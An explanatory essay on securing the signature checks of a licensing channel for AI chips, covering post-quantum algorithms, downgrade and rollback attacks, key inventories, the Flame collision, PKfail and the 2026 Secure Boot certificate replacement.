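The security of LMS depends only on its hash function, which quantum computers would weaken much less. But the signer must keep an exact record of the one-time keys already used. Restoring an old backup could cause a key to be reused, which could let an attacker forge signatures. Each tree also has a limited number of keys. A regulator that issued weekly licences to 100,000 chips would use up the tree in the table in about ten weeks. LMS therefore suits firmware, which a manufacturer signs a few times a year.

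ML-DSA has no such limit and suits licences better. Its security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers have studied these problems for less time than factoring, and newer methods sometimes fail suddenly, so caution is reasonable. In 2022 Ward Beullens broke Rainbow in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow was not based on lattices, but it was a finalist in NIST's competition for quantum-resistant signatures and had survived years of review.

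A chip sold in 2026 and used for five years would outlast the NSA's 2030 deadline for using only quantum-resistant signatures on software and firmware in national security systems. The NSA's rules, issued in September 2022, also ask makers to prefer these signatures by 2025. NIST published one such algorithm, ML-DSA, as a standard in August 2024. NIST's draft timetable from that November would phase out 2,048-bit RSA keys after 2030 and forbid all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035.

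Hardware makers have only partly adopted signatures that resist quantum computers. Nvidia's H100 identifies itself with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key, which is secure today but which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, an open design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks firmware. Its first version used elliptic curves and could also check LMS signatures, and its second added ML-DSA. A policy channel could use the same components.

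### Replaceable algorithms and downgrade attacks

A chip's designers can put the code that checks signatures in ROM or in firmware. Code in ROM cannot be changed, which protects it from attackers but also prevents the manufacturer from repairing it. The manufacturer can update code in firmware, but that code is only as trustworthy as the check on the firmware. The obvious compromise is for ROM to check the firmware with the most conservative method available, such as LMS, and for the firmware to check licences with a method that the manufacturer can replace.

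Replacing an algorithm creates a period in which chips accept both the old one and the new one. An attacker then ignores the new one. In general,

cost of a forgery = lowest cost among the algorithms the chip accepts.

If a chip accepts both SHA-256 and SHA-1, an attacker only has to spend the $45,000 it takes to attack SHA-1. Leurent and Peyrin warn of this problem in internet protocols, where a man in the middle can downgrade a connection to SHA-1 even if only a few percent of connections normally use it. In their survey, many web servers preferred SHA-1 even when a better hash function was offered.

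The same can happen if the chip chooses the algorithm from a field in the licence. Signing the field does not help, just as signing the type field did not help the imaginary licence office. The chip has to store one algorithm with each public key in its own memory and ignore any algorithm named in the file. It would then use a key for ML-DSA with SHA-384 only to check signatures of that kind.

The chip must also be able to retire an algorithm permanently. It could burn a fuse that disables the old algorithm, and the ROM would then refuse to start any firmware that relied on it. The chip should burn the fuse only after it has verified a signature made with the new algorithm, because otherwise a faulty update could leave it unable to accept any signature. For the same reason, it should never disable its last working algorithm, no matter who signs the command.

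The update that moves a chip to a new signature algorithm has to be signed with the old one, which is safe only while the old one is secure. A chip that has spent three years in a warehouse might miss the transition, and if the old algorithm had been broken by then, there would be no safe way to update it. Chips should therefore leave the factory with two algorithms of different kinds, such as ML-DSA and LMS. The firmware could require a valid signature of each kind, so that a forger would have to break both. Each signature should use its own hash function, since a collision in a shared one would make both signatures valid for a forged update.

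If owners refuse the update that burns the fuse, a regulator can respond by signing new licences only with the new algorithm. This puts pressure on owners only while they can't afford to forge the old signature, so the regulator has to switch before they can.

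## Limiting who can sign, what a chip accepts and for how long

Replacing MD5 would have protected only newer versions of Windows from Flame's fake update, so a review of a chip's policy channel also has to cover who can sign and what the chip accepts. The list of keys comes first in this table because the other four checks require it.

| Check | Cost | How a failure shows | Would it have stopped Flame's update? |
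|---|---|---|---|
| List every key whose signature the chip accepts | Staff time, again after every change | The chip contains a key that nobody can explain | Yes, if Microsoft had then closed the licensing branch |
| Give each purpose its own root | More private keys to guard | A test chip accepts a rule signed under the licence root | Yes |
| Require a stated use at every level below the root | Issuers must settle the uses in advance | A test chip accepts a certificate with no stated use | Probably |
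| Reject every field the chip does not use | New fields have to wait for new firmware | A test chip accepts a file with an extra field | Yes |
| Put random bits before anything the requester chose | A few bytes per file | Numbers in successive files follow a pattern | Only on Vista and Windows 7 |

### Listing the keys

The list has to include keys that can appoint other signers. In Secure Boot, which lets a PC start only software with an accepted signature, the most powerful keys sign changes to lists of other keys. As Microsoft (2025) explains, the PC maker's Platform Key is at the top. Below it are the Key Enrollment Keys, whose holders can change the lists of allowed and forbidden signers.

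For each key, the reviewer should record who holds it, which uses it can pass on to the certificates it signs, and whether an automatic service signs with it for outsiders. Microsoft's licensing service would have stood out on this list, because it could pass on code signing and it answered requests from any customer. Microsoft reviewed its certificates after Flame, and MajorGeeks' *Microsoft releases critical updates in response to the Flame virus* (2012) reports that it revoked 28 of them that July.

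A device may contain a key that nobody meant to ship, so reading the manufacturer's documents is not enough. *PKfail*, a 2024 investigation by the firmware security company Binarly, traced one such key to American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to PC makers. AMI had apparently put a test Platform Key in its sample code and expected the PC makers to replace it. Many never did, even though the certificates contained phrases such as "DO NOT TRUST". More than 10 percent of the firmware images Binarly scanned contained one of 22 different test keys. The affected images were for almost 900 devices and were released between May 2012 and June 2024.

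Somebody, probably an employee of a device manufacturer, had published the private half of one test key on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a file with a four-character password. Anyone who had the key could add a signer to an affected PC and run their own code before Windows started.

LABScon's *PKfail* (2024) gives a later count, in which 791 of the 10,095 firmware images uploaded to Binarly's free checker were affected. That is about 8 percent, though people who already suspected a problem may have been more likely to upload images. The publicity seems to have worked, since *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports no affected devices among those released so far in 2025.

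A text search of the finished firmware would have found many of these keys years earlier. A reviewer of AI chips should likewise read the keys out of a chip bought on the open market and compare them with the manufacturer's list.

### A root for each purpose

An AI chip might need four separate roots, one each for firmware, rules, licences and the certificates that prove a chip's identity. To test that they are separate, an engineer signs a harmless file of each kind under each of the three wrong roots and tries to load it. The chip should refuse all twelve combinations.

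Four 256-bit root hashes take 1,024 bits, probably more than the spare fuses on Petrie's chip can hold, but the manufacturer can put them in ROM or burn a single hash of the whole list into fuses. Guarding the four private keys costs more than storing the hashes, since each key needs its own secure hardware and staff.

The protection works in only one direction, because whoever can sign firmware can still change how the chip checks licences. So no automatic service should sign anything under the firmware root.

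Microsoft has split one of its Secure Boot certificates in two. The original, from 2011, covered both other companies' startup programs and option ROMs, the small programs built into add-in cards. Each of the 2023 replacements covers only one of these, so a computer that needs only option ROMs no longer has to trust the startup programs. Matrosov and Pagani found a faulty startup module with a genuine signature under the 2011 certificate. An attacker could use the module to get past Secure Boot on any computer that trusted that certificate.

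### Stated uses and unused fields

On Windows, a CA certificate that lists no uses passes on whatever uses its issuer allows. A chip should treat a missing list as no permission. The formula for allowed uses stays the same, except that L is empty when the field is missing. "Microsoft LSRA PA" listed no uses, so under this rule no certificate below it could have signed code, whatever uses Flame's makers listed in their own certificate.

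The rule would probably have stopped Flame, but it would also have broken the licensing service. To fix the service, Microsoft would have had to write a list of permitted uses for "Microsoft LSRA PA", and somebody might have copied both uses from the level above. A narrower use, such as signing Windows updates, would have been safer than signing code in general, because the licensing branch would have had no reason to include it.

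The forgery also depended on hiding 887 bytes in the certificate's issuerUniqueID field. Microsoft's software recognized that field but ignored it, so a rule against unknown fields would not have caught the hidden bytes. The chip has to reject every field it does not use. That rule would also have stopped the simpler attack on older Windows, because the code that checked programs did not use the Hydra extension.

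The strictest version is a file of fixed length with every entry in a fixed place. Petrie's licence has three entries, which at eight bytes each would fit in 24 bytes. An attacker would have no room for computed blocks.

Strict rules can also reject genuine files. Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026) warns that programs may fail if they require a particular Microsoft certificate or algorithm, because Microsoft is replacing both. Microsoft had already found such programs in its tests. The paper advises developers to let Windows check whether a signature is valid.

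That is good advice for a program running on Windows, but a chip has no other system to rely on, so it needs strict rules of its own, and the manufacturer has to plan how to change them. If the regulator added an entry to its licences, for instance, chips with old firmware would reject the new format, and the regulator would have to issue both formats until the owners had updated.

### Random bits before the requester's data

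Flame's makers had to hit a one-millisecond window, which might have taken about 50 attempts. If Microsoft had put 64 random bits in the serial number, they would have had to guess one value out of 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

The attackers could have requested many certificates, hoping that one would get the serial number they had guessed. But each prepared collision also depended on the certificate's start time, so only certificates issued in the right second could match. Even if the server had issued a million in that second, the chance of a match would have been one in 18 trillion. A chip licence without a date would remove this time limit, but an attacker making a million requests a second would still need about 585,000 years on average. Preparing 1,000 collisions would shorten this to 585 years and cost $5 million, on Sotirov's assumption of $5,000 each.

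The CA/Browser Forum, which sets the rules for website certificates, requires at least 64 random bits in each serial number. For chip licences, the regulator has to draw the bits itself after the request arrives, because an owner who supplied them could choose them to produce a collision. The bits must also come before the owner's data. If they came after the blocks he computed to create the collision, both messages would end with the same bits and still collide.

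A chip cannot check whether a number is random, so a reviewer should request several licences in a row and look for a pattern like the one in Microsoft's serial numbers.

### Several signers

Requiring several signatures does not protect against a collision if every signer signs the same weak hash, as in the example of the five states.

Each signer can prevent this by choosing a fresh random value and hashing it together with the file:

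signer's hash = H(random value followed by file)

Each signature includes its random value so that the chip can repeat the calculation. To transfer five signatures to another file, an attacker would have to prepare two files that collide when preceded by each of the five random values, before the signers had chosen any of them. LMS, the hash-based signature method, already includes such a value. The value adds about 32 bytes to each signature. The signers must receive the final file before they choose their values, and nobody may change it afterwards.

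### Public logs and the certificates for 1.1.1.1

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record website certificates. After the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, the companies behind the system wanted a way to detect misissued certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed proof that at least two logs have recorded it.

The logs worked, but slowly, in the case of 1.1.1.1, a service run by the American company Cloudflare that translates website names into network addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it had issued them for internal tests and destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this, but it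 saw no sign that anybody had misused the certificates. The serial number of one certificate begins with eight bytes that look random, so Fina seems to have followed the rule on random bits, which does not prevent a CA from signing something it should not.

Nobody at Cloudflare noticed the certificates for a year and a half. Its own monitoring service did not send alerts for certificates that name a numeric address. Cloudflare also had too many certificates to review by hand, and it had not turned on alerts for all its names because they would have been so numerous. Outsiders noticed the certificates at the start of September 2025, but Cloudflare's staff misfiled two private reports before they saw a public one, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, which noted that three of the certificates were still valid. Microsoft, whose list of trusted roots included Fina, blocked the certificates about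 nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it.

Most programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 do not require proof that a certificate was logged, so an attacker would not have logged these certificates. Fina had logged them anyway, and Cloudflare therefore called the discovery lucky.

A log would have helped even less against Flame. If Microsoft had logged all its licence certificates in 2010, the log would have contained the legitimate sibling certificate but not the forged "MS" certificate.

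A chip can close this gap by accepting a file only with proof that a log has recorded that exact file. The log has to hash the whole file itself with a collision-resistant hash function. If the proof covered only the file's serial number or the signer's MD5 hash, a forger could copy it from the harmless file along with the signature. If the proof covers the whole file, the forger would have to submit the forged file to the log. The regulator would then find a file there that carries its valid signature but that it never issued, which is strong evidence of a collision or a stolen key.

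A regulator could monitor such a log more easily than Cloudflare could, because it could automatically compare every entry with its own records. But the chip would need the log's public keys, which would then belong on the list of keys. A public log could also reveal how many chips each owner runs, unless the regulator published only hashes of the licences.

### Revoking a signer when the chip is offline

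A chip without a connection cannot fetch a list of revoked keys, and a smuggler would keep the chip offline. Revocation therefore has to work without the chip receiving a message. An expiry date needs a clock that the owner cannot set back. Petrie's design avoids that problem because the chip counts its own clock cycles.

Licences expire, but the regulator's key does not, so anyone who stole it could sign new licences forever. A chip could limit this by storing several of the regulator's public keys and accepting each one only for certain licence numbers. Suppose each chip's licences are numbered from 1 and last at most a week. With ten keys, the first would be valid only for licences 1 to 26, the second for 27 to 52, and so on for five years. Someone who stole the first private key could keep a chip running for at most 26 weeks, and the regulator could leave the later private keys in a vault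 until it needed them.

Rollback is a separate danger, in which an attacker installs an old, genuinely signed file that has known flaws. BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023, took control of fully patched Windows 11 computers by exploiting flaws in older startup programs. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft* (2026), this worked until Microsoft revoked the signatures on those programs. Secure Boot uses a list to block such programs, but Matrosov and Pagani found that the version on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body behind Secure Boot, lacked several entries that Microsoft's version had. PC makers who relied on the Forum's version left computers open to a publicly known attack for more than six months.

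A counter is simpler than listing the old versions one by one. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept and refuses anything below it. If it stores the number in fuses, it has to burn one fuse for each increase. Ordinary binary counting would not work, because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) changes a 1 back to a 0, and a chip cannot restore a burned fuse.

But the counter also prevents a return to the previous version after a bad update. In 2026 an administrator of more than 7,000 HP computers found that new firmware sent a test machine into recovery mode every time he forced the Secure Boot certificates onto it. Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) reports that going back to the previous firmware solved the problem. If a counter had been raised on the day of the release, he could not have gone back. A manufacturer should therefore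 publish a new version first and raise the minimum only after the version has proved reliable.

### Stopping or continuing without a fresh policy

A PC that missed the replacements for Microsoft's expiring Secure Boot certificates in 2026 still starts and installs ordinary updates, but it gets no new protection for the startup process, including new entries on the list of forbidden programs (Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026)).

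Windows Update will be stricter. The certificates that Windows uses to check Microsoft's update servers expire in May or June 2027, depending on the version of Windows. Computers without the replacements will then lose access to the service, according to *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (Pogorelec, 2026). Owners of supported versions can restore access by installing an update manually.

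Continuing to run under old rules suits PCs, because most owners want the new protection and would suffer if the machine stopped. An AI chip has to stop eventually, because a smuggler would prefer to keep running it under old rules. Suppose a licence lasts 7 days and the chip then runs for a grace period of 14 more. An honest data centre can keep running through a two-week outage at the regulator's office, and a smuggler gets at most 21 days from the last licence. The chip has to record in permanent memory how much of the grace period it has used, or the owner could restart the chip to get another 14 days.

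A stopped chip also needs a recovery method that does not depend on the chip's normal operation, like Microsoft's manual update. Otherwise a chip that had spent a year in a warehouse would be useless to its legitimate buyer.

### Replacing a root in hardware

Microsoft's effort to replace its Secure Boot certificates is the best available test of whether a company can change the trusted keys in hardware that other people own. Microsoft issued the certificates in 2011 and began distributing replacements in 2024, before the originals expired on 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026), a Microsoft director called the work "one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across the Windows ecosystem".

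Microsoft could not do this alone, because the PC maker has to sign a new Key Enrollment Key with its Platform Key, according to *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates* from fwupd, a project that distributes firmware updates on Linux. At least one manufacturer has reportedly lost the private half of its Platform Key.

Most supported PCs received the new certificates automatically, but in April 2026 HP released firmware that left some business computers stuck in a loop of recovery screens. Windows Latest's *HP admits its latest BIOS update is bricking Windows 11* (2026) reports that the fault could also stop the new certificates from installing. Some ASUS boards refused the list of forbidden programs until the owner temporarily turned off Secure Boot. A journalist who tried to update 10 to 15 PCs gave up on one and replaced its motherboard.

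By July, Microsoft had paused the change on machines with known faults (Windows Latest, *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs*, 2026). TechRadar warned that some older machines might never be able to install the certificates because their makers no longer supply updates (Collins, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*, 2026). After the last certificate expired in October, PCs without the new ones still started, according to Maldonado (*Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, 2026).

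Letting PCs continue made these failures tolerable. Microsoft said a machine that had been offline for months would receive the new certificates when it next connected, with no deadline (Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (2026)). But a PC that still trusts the 2011 certificates would accept anything signed with a stolen 2011 key.

A maker of AI chips would have an easier technical task, since it controls a few models rather than thousands of combinations of boards and firmware. It could also avoid writing new keys into devices already in use, the step that failed on the HP computers. If each chip left the factory with a spare root whose private key nobody had used, switching to it would take only a signed command to burn a fuse. Owners might refuse to run the command, but the regulator could withhold their licences, as with a change of algorithm.

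### What passes every check

Anyone who steals a signing key can produce valid signatures. In April 2023 a criminal group broke into the computer maker MSI and published 1.5 terabytes of its files. The files included 27 keys for signing firmware images and four private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's check on a PC's firmware. The Boot Guard keys affected 116 MSI devices. MSI cannot easily replace them because Boot Guard uses a hash burned into the hardware, and Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked keys in firmware released in 2025. The theft also shows that requiring several signatures offers less protection when one company stores the keys in one place, because they can leak together.

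Matrosov and Pagani also counted the Platform Keys that manufacturers used between 2021 and 2024, and found 6 at Acer and 154 at Lenovo. Acer has fewer keys to guard, but one leaked key would expose a smaller share of Lenovo's machines. A chip regulator faces the same choice, and could reasonably use one well-guarded key for rules and several for the licences it signs every day.

A government can also compel a signer. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write and sign special iPhone software so that the FBI could guess a dead gunman's passcode. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way in. If Apple had complied, the signature would have been genuine. Requiring signers in rival countries would make such an order harder to enforce, and a mandatory public log would make it harder to keep secret, but neither would help if the governments agreed.

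Attackers can also corrupt a program before the publisher signs it. Hackers whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence broke into the system SolarWinds used to compile its network management software. In 2020 SolarWinds signed and distributed the altered program, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Requiring several signatures would not have caught the change if every signer had received the same finished file. The signers would have had to compile the source code independently and compare their results byte by byte before signing. This is practical for flexHEG, whose designers want to publish the code, but Nvidia would have to show the other signers its firmware source code.
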